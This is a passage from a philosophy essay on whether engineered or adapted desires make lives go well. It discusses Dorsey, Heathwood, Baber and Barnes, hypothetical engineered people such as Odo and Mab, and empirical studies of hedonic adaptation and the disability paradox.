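In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, Dale Dorsey (2019) starts from a result that seems absurd. If satisfying our preferences is what benefits us, prudence appears to be neutral between getting what we prefer and engineering ourselves to prefer what we have. In a case he adapts from Arneson, someone with Olympic ambitions faces a future of mixed success. A pill would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he could easily manage. Dorsey accepts that the pill might raise his well-being, but holds that our prudential reasons, the reasons we have to look after our own interests, concern only what is good for us independently of the act we are considering. The value that shuffleboard would have after the pill therefore can't be a reason to take it.

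This avoids making well-being depend on who is judging it, and it allows the hypnotist to have no reason to implant a desire but a good reason to satisfy it once it is there. But prudence is supposed to be concern for one's own good, so if the pill would make the athlete better off, it is mysterious why prudence should count against taking it. Dorsey calls contentment with shuffleboard a terrible tragedy, and I suspect that most people who agree think the athlete would be worse off. If so, the example is evidence against the scores that Dorsey concedes.

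Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change...*, defends the neutrality that Dorsey finds absurd. Dorsey's later example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests or take a pill that will permanently make her prefer to remain a pilot, and she will be equally well off either way. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. Heathwood suggests that we agree for other reasons: we dislike mind-altering pills, Faith's ambition is long-standing, and being an astronaut seems the greater achievement.

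Heathwood removes these influences with the example of Riesen, who must paint his house white or grey. Riesen has never cared about house colours before. He now prefers white, but he would come to prefer grey if he thought a little longer, and he'll be glad of whichever he picks. If the effects of an act on our desires can't count in its favour, Riesen ought to choose white immediately and thinking longer would be a mistake, which can't be right.

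Riesen is a convincing counterexample to Dorsey's principle in its general form, but I am less sure that the example settles the case of Faith. Riesen has only a passing inclination towards white, whereas Faith has organised years of her life around becoming an astronaut, and someone with reactive sympathies will think that this commitment is what gives her ambition its claim. Heathwood treats the age of the desire as a distortion, which is fair against Dorsey, because Dorsey doesn't rest his case on it. A narrower principle that protects only settled, important desires would survive the Riesen example, though its defenders would still have to explain why Faith should protect her ambition if she would be no worse off without it.

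Heathwood's last example is more relevant to engineered people. Steven is severely depressed and will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, where the winters are cold. Two drugs would cure him completely. One would also make him prefer cold weather, and the other would make him prefer warm weather. At present he doesn't care about the climate or about whether he will like it. Obviously he should take the drug that will make him like the cold, but its only advantage over the other is that it will fit his preferences to the life he is going to lead.

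That is manufactured contentment, and it seems entirely benign. But it is uncomfortably similar to what Huxley's technicians do when they give embryos destined for the tropics a horror of cold. The technicians use pain and serve an employer who has already decided where these people will work. Those are good reasons to object to the technicians, but they don't show that a worker who likes the heat is worse off than one who can't stand it.

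A proactive theorist can still find reasons for Faith to keep her ambition. She may have reason to be true to herself, and other people may have reason to respect her autonomy. But a large enough gain in her well-being would outweigh these reasons. Zinke faces the same difficulty with a teenager who has a terrible voice but longs to be a pop star. It seems right for her parents to interest her in something else, but wrong to put everybody into the preference adjustment machine. The principle that we should satisfy people's existing preferences if we can, and change them only if we can't, would explain both judgments. But Zinke doubts that anyone who values only satisfaction can justify this principle, because the natural justification appeals to autonomy or personal identity.

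### Coherence among desires

Some desire theorists hope to judge changes of desire without saying what is worth wanting. *The Desire Machine* lists several norms they might use. People should not want both a thing and its opposite, or want what they know to be impossible. If they want each of two things, they should want both together. They should want the means to their ends, and they should not wish to be rid of the desires they have. On this approach, a change is rational when it brings a person's set of desires closer to a stable, harmonious balance. Entering the machine replaces the whole set, so it would not be rational.

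Forrester has several objections. Observation keeps supplying new material when we revise our beliefs, but it is unclear what does this for desires. The standard of coherence is also too easy to meet. A person with no desires is perfectly coherent, and Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia was coherent with everything else he wanted. Finally, an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of the desires they had at five, though nothing has gone wrong.

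The last objection may be a little hasty. Each year's changes could be a modest extension of the year before, even if the total change is not. But then the planner could run the machine slowly and defend its changes in the same way. Higher-order desires don't prevent this either. Agnes may strongly want nobody to tamper with her wish to write her history, but Zinke answers that the operator should remove that higher-order desire first, and only then change the wish it protects.

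Forrester's final objection is that we can use coherence only to judge whether to enter the machine. People already inside would still have more well-being than the rest of us, and lowering their score requires Forrester's appeal to fitting desires. Coherence is even less help with Odo. His planner gave him harmonious desires from the beginning, so there is no change to criticise, and he probably satisfies the norms better than Ruth does.

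### People who never wanted anything else

The reactive view is strongest when someone has earlier desires to be loyal to, as Faith and the man with the Olympic ambitions do. Odo has none. The wants the planner gave him are his existing wants, so a reactive theorist who agrees that Agnes benefits from the barometer once she wants it must also agree that Odo benefits when he gets what he wants. The theorist can deny that the planner did Odo a favour by giving him those wants, but that doesn't reduce the 50 points Odo gets from living his life.

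A stricter theory that counted only the desires a person had before anyone shaped them would exclude nearly all desires, because a newborn wants milk and warmth and acquires nearly everything else from parents, friends and accident. Ruth's concert hall would then do her no good either. To count Ruth's desires but not Odo's, a theorist needs some difference between her upbringing and his manufacture that matters to how well their lives go, and the order in which they acquired their desires isn't such a difference.

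Goodin (1991), in *Actual Preferences, Actual People*, gives a different reason to resist the sums. He argues that wants have no moral claims of their own. They belong to particular people, and utilitarians should care about how those people's lives go, including whether they fulfil their projects. This is a good reason not to swap Faith's wants for ones that are easier to satisfy. But the same reasoning counts in Odo's favour. He is a particular person too, his projects are succeeding, and judged by what each of them wants, his life is going better than Ruth's.

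## Can a desire theorist accept that engineered people live good lives?

A desire theorist could accept that Odo is far better off than Ruth. Heathwood accepts similar verdicts about most of the desires that critics call defective. He thinks these verdicts seem to count against desire theories only because we confuse them with other claims. His examples are individuals with odd or implanted tastes, not engineered populations, but his replies apply to both.

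### Bad in itself and bad on the whole

Something is bad in itself for a person if a life that contains it is worse for them than an otherwise identical life without it. Something is bad all things considered if the person would have had a better life without it. Heathwood's reply about the thirsty man and the polluted river relies on this distinction, which he also applies to a patient who dreads the drill and wants to skip the dentist. If the patient were going to die straight after the appointment whatever he did, it would be better for him to skip it and spend his last minutes on something he wanted to do. So skipping it is bad for him only because it leads to toothaches later.

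An advertised gadget can likewise be bad all things considered for a buyer who breaks the household budget to get it, though Heathwood thinks it benefits a buyer who can afford it and stays glad of it. Some will object that the buyer doesn't *really* want the gadget. Heathwood can make sense of this only if it means that the desire conflicts with many of the buyer's other desires, in which case satisfying it may again be bad all things considered. By that standard, a well-designed person has more authentic desires than almost anyone, because the planner has made sure that none of them conflict. Anyone who finds this absurd probably thinks that a desire's authenticity depends on how the person acquired it.

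The example closest to Ivo and his pegs is John Rawls's man who wants only to count blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Heathwood asks what we mean by calling this desire pointless, and his best guess is that we mean the activity lacks excellence. He rejects the other readings he considers. Counting grass isn't a poor means to some further end, since the man wants to do it for its own sake, and it isn't morally bad. It is morally neutral, but so are playing the piano and climbing rocks, which few people would call pointless. Fun can't be what gives the piano a point, because the grass counter has fun too. Heathwood thinks that a life can lack excellence without being any worse for the person living it, and he adds that we would probably harm the man by stopping him.

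This shows that "pointless" needn't mean "of no benefit", but it doesn't show that excellence is no part of a person's good. A critic who thinks that people benefit from doing something excellent can accept every step except the last. The point about harm doesn't settle the matter either. The critic can agree with almost everyone else that it would be cruel to take the man's grass away, since he would be miserable and have nothing to replace it, and still deny that a life spent counting grass is a very good one.

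### Rating a life on several scales

Heathwood explains our distaste by saying that we care about more than welfare. He treats virtue, dignity, excellence and achievement as separate scales for rating a life. Satisfying a desire can lower a life on one of these scales without lowering it on the others. He suggests that satisfying some desires may necessarily be degrading and still be good for the person.

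Heathwood's best evidence that a life can rate high on one scale and low on another is a case from the philosopher Fred Feldman. A terrorist hates children, wants nothing more than to see them suffer, and gets what he wants. Heathwood says that the terrorist is well off, and that this is partly why we are so outraged. It is unjust that such a man thrives, and a theory on which he fared badly couldn't explain the injustice.

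But this explanation doesn't extend to Ivo. Nobody resents Ivo's happiness or thinks he hasn't earned it. People feel sorry for him, and we usually feel sorry for people because we think things are going badly for them. Heathwood imagines a desire theorist exclaiming "What a pity!" about a contented but degraded man, and then insisting that the man is well off. That is coherent, because we can think something is a pity without pitying anybody. The desire theorist then has to say that people who think they pity Ivo are really regretting a fact about the world. Some may be, but others will say, after thinking it over, that they are sorry for *him*.

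Heathwood considers the complaint that his notion of welfare is so thin that no objection could count against it. He replies that writers on well-being standardly distinguish it from virtue and achievement. He also insists that the theory could be false, and he thinks this simple version probably is, because of desires about remote matters that the person may never hear of. Welfare still matters in practice because it gives people reasons to act, so the grass counter has a reason to count grass.

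Heathwood accepts, however, that a person's welfare may not by itself give anyone else a reason to promote it. He thinks that other people's reasons come from what is good overall, which may depend partly on whether people enjoy something pointless. Suppose a carpenter has time to mend either Ivo's mallet or a cellist's bow, and that Ivo and the cellist would benefit equally. If pointlessness matters, the carpenter may have more reason to help the cellist. The ranking of pursuits that the desire theorist kept out of the theory of welfare would then affect our decisions about whom to help.

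### Being driven and being delighted

So far, any basic desire has counted towards well-being. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, argues that this includes too much, because "desire" has two senses and only desires in the sense of *genuine attraction* matter to well-being. To want something in this sense is to find it appealing and view it with some enthusiasm. To want something in the *behavioural* sense is to be disposed to try to get it. Heathwood borrows an example from Parfit to show the ambiguity. Someone planning a day out can tell a friend, without contradiction, that they want to do what the friend wants to do, not what they themselves want to do. The strength of a behavioural desire depends on which things a person would choose over others, while the strength of a genuine attraction depends on how much the thing appeals to them.

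The distinction explains some ordinary cases. You crave the last slice of pizza, claim to be full so that your friend will take it, and never regret it. You got what you most wanted in the behavioural sense, so a theory based on behavioural desire implies that you did what was best for yourself. But the slice was what appealed to you, so Heathwood can say that you made a sacrifice. Similarly, a smoker who resists intense cravings for a month does what he chooses at every moment, yet anyone who has tried it will say it was a bad month.

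It also explains why some satisfied desires seem to do no good. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with a strange disposition to turn on any radio he sees turned off, though he doesn't look forward to the music or to anything else about it. Heathwood thinks turning on radios does this man no good, and he suspects that Parfit's addict is like him, since Parfit stipulates that the injections are neither pleasant nor painful.

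An obvious counterexample is a perfectly cool being that plays chess, aims to win, and wins, since winning seems good for it. Heathwood suspects that we are picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who cares about things and even cries. He says we should instead picture a being like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that finds no appeal in winning and doesn't mind losing. He concludes that neither winning nor anything else could be good for such a being.

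This rules out some engineered people. Suppose a planner breeds porters who carry loads because they can't help it, and who neither like nor mind the work. If nothing else appeals to them, they don't have good lives. Nor does it help to condition people through fear and then satisfy their wish to avoid what they fear. Heathwood discusses Lois, who overhears museum visitors talking about being eaten by a dinosaur and strongly prefers that this not happen to her. She knows there is no danger, so satisfying the preference does her no good. A worker with Huxley's horror of cold, who lives in the tropics and never expects to leave, is in much the same position. Avoiding the cold adds nothing to her life, and she benefits from the heat only if she likes something about it.

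Heathwood's restriction doesn't rule out people who delight in their lives. He says he wants to count desires that are not autonomous. If Parfit's drug did appeal to the addict and had no ill effects, Heathwood thinks creating the craving would benefit the addict, even if the addict wished not to have it. He compares this to introducing someone to a new food or hobby. Odo and Ivo enjoy what they do, so their lives still count as good on his view.

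The restriction may help the planner in two ways. First, the patients of Forrester's desire machine approve of everything that happens and do nothing about it, which was a reason to doubt that they have desires at all. But for Heathwood, the desires that matter involve finding something appealing, and he leaves open whether a person could be genuinely attracted to something without any motivation to pursue it. If that is possible, patients who are thrilled by whatever happens may be extremely well off. Second, people with difficult ambitions may count as less well off. Ruth may spend many mornings at her drawing board out of resolve, with no appetite for the work, as the smoker spends his month. Those hours would then do little for her, while Odo would still get the full benefit of his porridge.

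### When preferences adapt

Real people who have adapted to hardship seem to pose the same problem for the desire theorist, and they are harder to dismiss as fantasy. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that most of the standard examples do not involve deformed preferences. One of these examples is Nussbaum's description of Jayamma, who hauls bricks at a kiln in India for starvation wages and doesn't complain. Nussbaum thinks Jayamma's circumstances have deformed her preferences. On Baber's account, a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given the relevant information, and needn't involve any yearning. Jayamma would gladly take a better job, but she has good evidence that she won't get one and sees no point in fretting about it.

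Another of Nussbaum's subjects, Vasanti, stayed for years with a violent husband. According to Baber, she ranked a home without beatings first, a home with occasional beatings second, and destitution last, and she believed she could not have the first. When she learned that her own family would take her in, she left.

Baber's view also explains why it is usually better to improve a life than to adjust to it. A dieter who has stopped craving cheese would still choose it if it weren't fattening, so losing the craving does not satisfy the preference. But this explanation applies only while the preference survives. Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change, as they apparently did for the hostages in a 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, one of whom begged the prime minister to let her leave with her captors. People engineered to have preferences like hers would turn down an escape like Vasanti's,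 and on Baber's view they would be better off staying where they are.

Baber's answer is also hard to combine with Heathwood's. If Jayamma feels no pull towards a better job, her preference for one is merely behavioural, so Heathwood can't say that leaving it unsatisfied makes her life worse now. He can say that a better job would give her many things she would come to enjoy. That is surely true, but it appeals to desires she doesn't have yet, and the planner justifies creating new desires in the same way.

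Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no stand on whether the typical examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. This is plausible, because plenty of adaptation is harmless. A girl who grows too tall for ballet and comes to love rowing has adapted to her limited options, but nobody thinks rowing does her less good as a result. A preference can also be troubling without being an adaptation, like the passion for pegs that Ivo gets from a chance mutation in one version of his story. So a critic who points out that engineered people's desires were shaped to fit their circumstances hasn't yet explained what is wrong with those desires.

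If adaptation isn't the defect, a desire theorist could ask whether the person approves of the preference on reflection. The rower does, while someone who has learned to settle for scraps may be ashamed of the preference. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, proposes a similar test for strange desires. He holds that satisfying a desire benefits someone if and only if they could, if asked, describe its object so that others can see what they find good in it. A woman who wants to watch the sunset because the colours are gorgeous passes. If all she can say is that she was brought up to watch it, we should doubt that watching it does her any good. On this view, the grass counter's hobby is good for him if he can tell us what he sees in it.

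Ivo could probably meet Bruckner's condition by saying that he likes to see the pegs standing up to the wind. Huxley's Betas could meet it too, since they were taught in their sleep that Alphas work too hard, which is an intelligible reason to be glad not to be one. The people most likely to fail are the lowest castes, whose brains the technicians have stunted. But a newborn can't say what is good about warm milk either, and the milk is still good for the baby. Taken literally, Bruckner's condition excludes some engineered people because they can't explain themselves, which seems to be the wrong reason.

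The time from which we judge a change in someone's preferences also matters. Suppose that Sunniva, at twenty, can either go to university or join a closed religious community that will teach her to want very little. She joins, and by forty she loves the life. Leaving would now make her miserable, so staying is better for her than going to university. It doesn't follow that joining was the better choice at twenty. University would also have changed what she wanted, and it might have led to a life containing far more that she cared about. So we can accept that Sunniva's life suits her now and still say that joining was a poor choice.

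The distinction lets a desire theorist share much of the critic's unease about conditioned adults. It is less useful for people who had no earlier self, though it still partly applies to Huxley's case, because the embryos that the technicians stunt could have developed normally. If such an embryo would have grown into someone with more satisfied desires, even a desire theorist can say that the stunting made her worse off. But if she would have become as frustrated as Ruth, the theorist has to say that it made her better off.

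### A worker who loves her job

Suppose Mab comes from an improved version of Huxley's hatchery, where the staff give embryos a love of heat instead of a horror of cold. She works in a tropical factory, pressing lids onto jars. She finds this delightful every day, is fond of the people beside her on the line, and never needs *soma*. Her desires match Odo's in number and strength, and she satisfies them all, so she scores 50 to Ruth's 16.

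Heathwood's defence explains away much of what people feel about Mab. As with Ivo, boredom on her behalf and anger at her makers are no evidence that she is badly off. Someone who calls her life undignified may be right, and a desire theorist can agree. And because she likes the work, she is unlike the man who compulsively turns on radios.

Our wishes for someone we care about are harder to explain away. Suppose you must choose whether a foundling you will never see again grows up to live Mab's life or Ruth's. Many people would choose Ruth's and say they were doing so for the child's sake. Heathwood says that we want the people we love to achieve worthwhile things and to be good people, as well as to be well off. On his view, then, anyone who chooses Ruth's life makes the child much worse off to secure something else.

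We do sometimes make choices like that. Parents teach their children to be honest even though honesty will sometimes leave the children worse off, as most parents would admit. But they can point to the people whom dishonesty would hurt. Nobody is hurt if the foundling grows up to press lids onto jars, and those who choose Ruth's life don't feel that they have asked the child to sacrifice anything. If achievement is no part of the child's good, it is unclear for whose sake they want it. They can't be hoping to take pride in it, since they will never hear of the child again.

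A desire theorist can reply that people who choose this way don't believe in Mab's 50. They can imagine the excitement of designing a concert hall but not the delight of pressing a lid onto a jar, so they mark Mab down without noticing. This reply has some merit. If all of Ruth's buildings fall through and she dies bitter, most people will switch to Mab's life and think that anyone who still chooses Ruth's is sacrificing the child to an ideal. They evidently think contentment matters a great deal to how a life goes. But according to the theory, they should have switched much earlier, when Ruth was still satisfying six of her ten desires and Mab was already 34 points ahead. They may be discounting Mab's happiness, or they may be giving weight to something besides satisfaction, and we can't tell which from their choice alone.

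The question is easier once Mab is forty. Anyone who cares about her will then want the jars to keep coming and her friends to stay on the line, and nobody would wish her a sudden longing to build concert halls. A desire theorist would predict these wishes, but a critic who thinks Mab has missed out on a great deal can share them, because it is too late for her to have what she missed.

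## Does evidence on adaptation and disability show that contented people are mistaken?

People who pity Mab may be bad at imagining what it is like to love pressing lids onto jars. For decades, psychologists have compared how people expect to feel in hard circumstances with how people who live in them say they feel, and the expectations are often too gloomy. This seems to help the subjectivist, but a person who says she is content could be misreporting her feelings, or she could be reporting them accurately and still be wrong to conclude that her life is going well. Surveys can help detect misreporting, but they can't settle whether someone who really is content is also well off, because that depends on what well-being is.

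### How far do people adapt?

*Hedonic adaptation* is the tendency of people's feelings about a change to fade as they get used to it. In the strongest version of the idea, the *hedonic treadmill* of the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell, the feelings fade completely. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) explain in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* that, on this theory, people judge each new experience against a neutral level set by their earlier ones, and the new experience then shifts that level. Brickman and Campbell inferred that the happiest adults are those who had a moderately unhappy childhood, since almost everything afterwards seems good by comparison. If they were right, a planner could produce contentment more easily by making people's childhoods worse than by improving their later lives.

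Brickman and two colleagues tested the idea in 1978 by asking 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 controls to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, the controls 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. The winners' small lead could easily be due to chance. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the controls, though still above the middle of the scale. Yet an influential 1984 review reported that quadriplegics were no less happy than anyone else. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a draft textbook chapter on subjective well-being, adds that nobody ever replicated the study. And because Brickman's team interviewed each person only once, they couldn't show that anyone's happiness had fallen and then recovered.

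Panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, can show whether people adapt to disability. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas used two of them to follow 679 Germans and 272 Britons from before they became disabled until an average of seven and five years afterwards, respectively. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little. But many of them were old, and Replication Index suggests that some were in a general decline that would end in death. Their satisfaction may have stayed low because their health kept getting worse.

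Other researchers have reached different conclusions. De Hond, Bakx and Versteegh (2019), in *Can time heal all wounds*, note that two economists found considerable adaptation in one of Lucas's own data sets by using a different statistical model. De Hond and colleagues followed about 5,300 older people in 17 European countries and Israel who developed lasting difficulty with tasks such as shopping or managing money. The participants' life satisfaction returned to its earlier level, but their ratings of their own health did not.

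Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge*, used the same European survey and found less recovery. They followed more than 3,500 people who became unable to manage at least one basic daily activity, such as washing or dressing. People who regained the ability returned to their initial level of well-being, while those who remained disabled adapted much less. Needing help with shopping is probably easier to get used to than needing help with washing, which may explain some of the disagreement.

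In this study, life satisfaction fell by only 0.11 standard deviations at the onset of disability, while depression worsened by 0.27. So people judged their lives to be nearly as good as before, although they felt noticeably worse. An endorsement theorist who relied on their judgments would find a smaller loss than a hedonist would. The gap could mean that people had begun to expect less of a good life, or that a depression questionnaire picks up tiredness and bad sleep caused directly by the illness.

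The largest synthesis, *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012), combined longitudinal data on 65,911 people from 188 publications. It covered eight family and work events, including marriage, bereavement and unemployment, but not disability. For most of these events it found the opposite pattern, with stronger and more consistent effects on people's judgments of their lives than on their feelings. The effects varied by event, and an event's supposed desirability did not predict them.

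People adapt to some events more fully than others. Most people's satisfaction returns to its previous level within a couple of years of a wedding, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*. Unemployed people stay dissatisfied for as long as they are out of work. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction*, which followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years, even found that people did not fully recover after getting a new job. Replication Index reports that later studies with better controls did not find this lasting effect, but still found the long dissatisfaction during unemployment. Adaptation also does not always last. Kim and Tak (2025), in *Family Strength, Disability Acceptance, and Life Satisfaction in Older Adults*, tracked 437 Koreans with hearing disabilities and found that 15 per cent accepted their disability well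 at first but less well over time.

Subjectivists can show that unemployment is bad for people by citing what unemployed people say about their own lives. This weakens one common form of the objection to subjective theories, in which critics often assume that deprivation reliably makes people content, so that a theory based on people's attitudes will overlook it. Some poor people are surely content, but hardship produces contentment far less reliably than the hatchery in Huxley's *Brave New World*.

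People also adapt to improvements, which is a difficulty for the view that well-being is satisfaction. Replication Index describes a randomised experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay that gave very poor families prefabricated houses to replace shacks of cardboard and tin. Their satisfaction with their housing rose and stayed high. Their satisfaction with their quality of life also rose, but that gain disappeared within about 28 months. It is hard to believe that the houses had stopped benefiting them. The chapter suggests that when people judge their lives as a whole, they think about work, health and relationships, and not about housing. A desire theorist can say that the families were still getting something they wanted, whether or not they thought of it when they rated their lives.

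### The disability paradox

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, asked why many people with serious disabilities say they have a good life when most outsiders think their daily existence undesirable. They interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. The interviews were meant to explain such answers, not to estimate how common they are, so the figure may not hold for disabled people in general. Both these people and those who did not call their quality of life good tended to explain their answers by how well they had balanced body, mind and spirit and by how they got on with the people around them.

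People who are not paralysed expect life with paralysis to be much worse than paralysed people report. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, cites a finding that 86 per cent of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better, while only 17 per cent of emergency staff thought they would do so if they became quadriplegic. Gill helped to compile these facts for Not Dead Yet, a group that campaigns against assisted suicide and had reason to choose striking figures. But other surveys also show that outsiders rate life with paralysis very low. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008), in *Are They Really That Happy*, asked people with lung disease, diabetes or neither to rate life under various conditions on a scale from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). On average they gave quadriplegia 15.5, lower than the 24.4 they gave to losing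 a child in a car accident.

Outsiders seem to go wrong partly because they think only about what they would lose. Someone who imagines being paralysed pictures the stairs and the wheelchair, and forgets that there would still be friends, meals, jokes and films. *Adaptation and illness severity* reports that healthy people also underestimate how far they would adapt. They overrate the importance of the impairment itself, too. Replication Index reports that people with spinal injuries who have lost the use of all four limbs are about as satisfied as those who have lost the use of only their legs. Having enough money and feeling healthy are much better predictors of satisfaction.

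Chen, Tao and Chen (2026), in *Disability, Community Participation, and Life Satisfaction in Working-Age Cancer Survivors*, similarly found that disability was only weakly associated with life satisfaction among 2,999 Americans (a standardised coefficient of −0.12), while taking part in community life was strongly associated with it (0.57). They questioned each person only once, so the second association may exist partly because satisfied people go out more.

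Much of the outsiders' error is therefore factual. They are wrong about what a disabled person's life contains, and they could correct the mistake without changing their view of what makes a life good.

People born with a disability are the nearest real counterparts to engineered people, because they too never had to give up an earlier self's hopes. A 2014 study by the psychologist Kathleen Bogart found that people born with mobility disabilities were more satisfied with their lives than people who had acquired them. Whether someone was born disabled mattered more than how long they had been disabled, and people disabled for decades after an accident were still less satisfied. If people became satisfied just by getting used to a disability, its duration should have mattered more. Replication Index suggests that people who are born disabled form their idea of a good life with the disability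 already in it, whereas others have to revise an idea they formed without it. This supports the subjectivist's view that what people hope for affects how well their circumstances suit them. But nobody designed these people's desires to match what they would get, and they want the same sorts of things as everybody else.

### What a high rating can mean

Suppose Tomas, who lost the use of his legs three years ago, rates his life at 8 out of 10. He may have good friends, interesting work and a flat he can get around in, and his life may be going as well as he says. But he may also have changed how he uses the numbers, so that 8 now means "8 for someone in a wheelchair" and describes a life he would once have given a 5. Researchers call this *scale recalibration*. Or he may use the numbers as before but have lowered his standards, so that he is now truly satisfied with a life that would once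 have disappointed him.

Health researchers have often called all such changes "response shift". Ubel, Peeters and Smith (2010) recommend dropping the term because it lumps measurement errors together with real changes in people's quality of life. Tomas's 8 is misleading if he has recalibrated the scale, but it accurately measures how satisfied he is if his standards have changed.

People do recalibrate their ratings. Lacey and colleagues describe a survey in which older people rated their health higher when the top of the scale meant perfect health for someone their own age than when it meant perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the question said only "perfect health", they apparently took it to mean perfect health for their age.

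Lacey's team tested whether patients really think better of life with their illness or just use higher numbers on the rating scale. They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate 25 conditions, which ranged from dandruff to quadriplegia and included both diseases. If patients just use higher numbers, they should rate every condition higher than healthy people do but rank their own illness in the same place. If they really think better of life with the illness, they should rate and rank it higher but rate the other conditions the same. The results fitted the second prediction. Patients gave their own disease a higher rating and a higher rank than healthy people did, and the groups did not otherwise use the scale differently.

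The test has a weakness, though, because the researchers derived the ranks from the ratings. Someone with diabetes could have rated diabetes by the standards of diabetics and a hated boss by ordinary standards. Diabetes would then have moved up the order even though the patient thought no better of it. Participants saw their 25 ratings in order and could change them, which should have exposed some of these mismatches but perhaps not all. The test can also detect recalibration. Lacey, Loewenstein and Ubel (2011) used a similar method with 1,865 people in *Compared to what* and found recalibration in ratings of obesity but not of diabetes.

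Researchers can also ask people how they feel at the moment, which requires less judgment than rating a whole life. In a 2005 study, the psychologist Jason Riis and his colleagues prompted 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people to record their moods several times a day for a week. The two groups' moods were much the same, though the healthy people had expected dialysis to make people far more miserable.

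None of these methods shows whether Tomas has lowered his standards. Researchers can also ask people to re-rate how they were doing some years ago. If the new rating differs from the original, their standards may have changed, but so may their memories. Even a confirmed change in standards could have several explanations. The ethicist Paul Menzel and his colleagues list several ways patients adapt, including learning new skills, taking up different activities, changing goals, expecting less, and denying that anything is wrong. A man who takes up wheelchair basketball and a man who refuses to think about what he has lost may report the same satisfaction. Lacey and colleagues give the example of a woman who comes to care less about physical activity and more about spiritual pursuits, and they count the resulting gain as real.

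An endorsement theorist would agree with them, provided the woman knows what she is doing and her new values are her own. On that theory, lowering one's standards can make one's life go better, so evidence that Tomas has lowered his doesn't show that his life is going worse than he thinks. An objective-list theorist could accept the same data and say that Tomas has learned not to mind a loss.

### Does calling the satisfaction adaptive beg the question?

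Some critics accept that disabled people are as satisfied as they say, but discount their satisfaction as adaptive, like the fox's decision that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects this argument in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016). She defends the *mere-difference* view, which holds that a disability, like being gay, makes someone different but does not by itself make them worse off. On this view, disabled people may still do worse on average for reasons such as prejudice or buildings without ramps.

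Some adaptation is harmless, such as the tall girl's switch from ballet to rowing. Critics who call a preference adaptive to discredit it must therefore also think that the person has settled for something bad. So they can't dismiss a disabled person's contentment as adaptive unless they already believe that disability is bad for people. Barnes concludes that critics who do this assume the answer to the question in dispute and use it to reject the person's testimony, which is some of the best evidence about it.

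A gay man in a hostile country has fewer options than his straight neighbours, yet he may be glad to be gay and refuse a pill that would make him straight. Few people would now say that he has merely adapted to a misfortune. If his limited options don't discredit what he says, a disabled person's limited options shouldn't discredit what she says.

This argument shifts the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that contented people are always right. Critics can still discount someone's satisfaction if they have independent evidence against it. For Sen's battered slave, they can point to injuries and hunger. For disability, they could cite Lucas's figures, which show that people become much less satisfied when they become disabled. Barnes can reply that losing an ability one has built a life around is hard, but that it doesn't follow that lacking the ability is bad. Bogart's finding about people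 who were born disabled fits this reply well.

It is less clear that the argument helps Ivo, because disabled people's testimony has support that his lacks. Many of them have lived both with and without a disability. They also disagree with one another, so their contentment wasn't guaranteed, and they enjoy things that outsiders value too. An outsider who learns more about their lives usually finds more to like in them, but would find nothing in Ivo's life except pegs.

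The guarantee also weakens Ivo's testimony as evidence. He would have praised whatever life the planner had built him for, so his praise doesn't show whether this life is better than another. The same goes for Mab. If researchers gave Mab and her workmates the ranking test, they would no doubt place factory work near the top, and the results might well confirm that they use the scale as everyone else does. A critic could accept all this and still think the women are missing a great deal.

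A subjectivist can answer that this treats satisfaction as a measuring instrument, which is useful only if its readings can vary. On a subjective theory, the right attitude is part of what makes a life go well, not evidence that it is going well, so it doesn't matter that the planner guaranteed the attitude. Studies of patients can't settle this disagreement, since both sides agree about how the patients feel, but the studies can make us less confident in our pity. The emergency staff presumably knew a lot about spinal injuries and still badly misjudged what living with one is like, and most of us know much less about what it is like to love pegs.

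## Would full information or an ideal adviser screen out engineered desires?

Ideal-desire theorists can admit that Mab loves pressing lids onto jars and still doubt that it does her much good. On their view, her good depends on what she would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly, so a planner who wants her to live well has to give her a desire she would still have then. Whether a desire meets this condition depends on how much the theorist adds to Mab's knowledge, and on whether the better-informed person is still enough like Mab for that person's desires to determine what is good for her.

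### From better information to an ideal adviser

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, described an early version of the full-information account in *The Methods of Ethics*. On this version, a person's good is what they would desire if they had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. Sidgwick ultimately did not accept the account, but Heathwood finds its influence in Rawls. For Rawls, a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose after reviewing all the relevant facts, including what carrying out each plan would be like.

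James Griffin (1986) counted desires that rest on an appreciation of what their objects are like. As Raibley (2010) notes in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, Griffin judged a desire's strength by its place in a cool ranking, not by how intensely the person feels it. So the planner does not benefit Odo by making him crave his porridge intensely, unless Odo would also rank it high if he knew what else there was to want.

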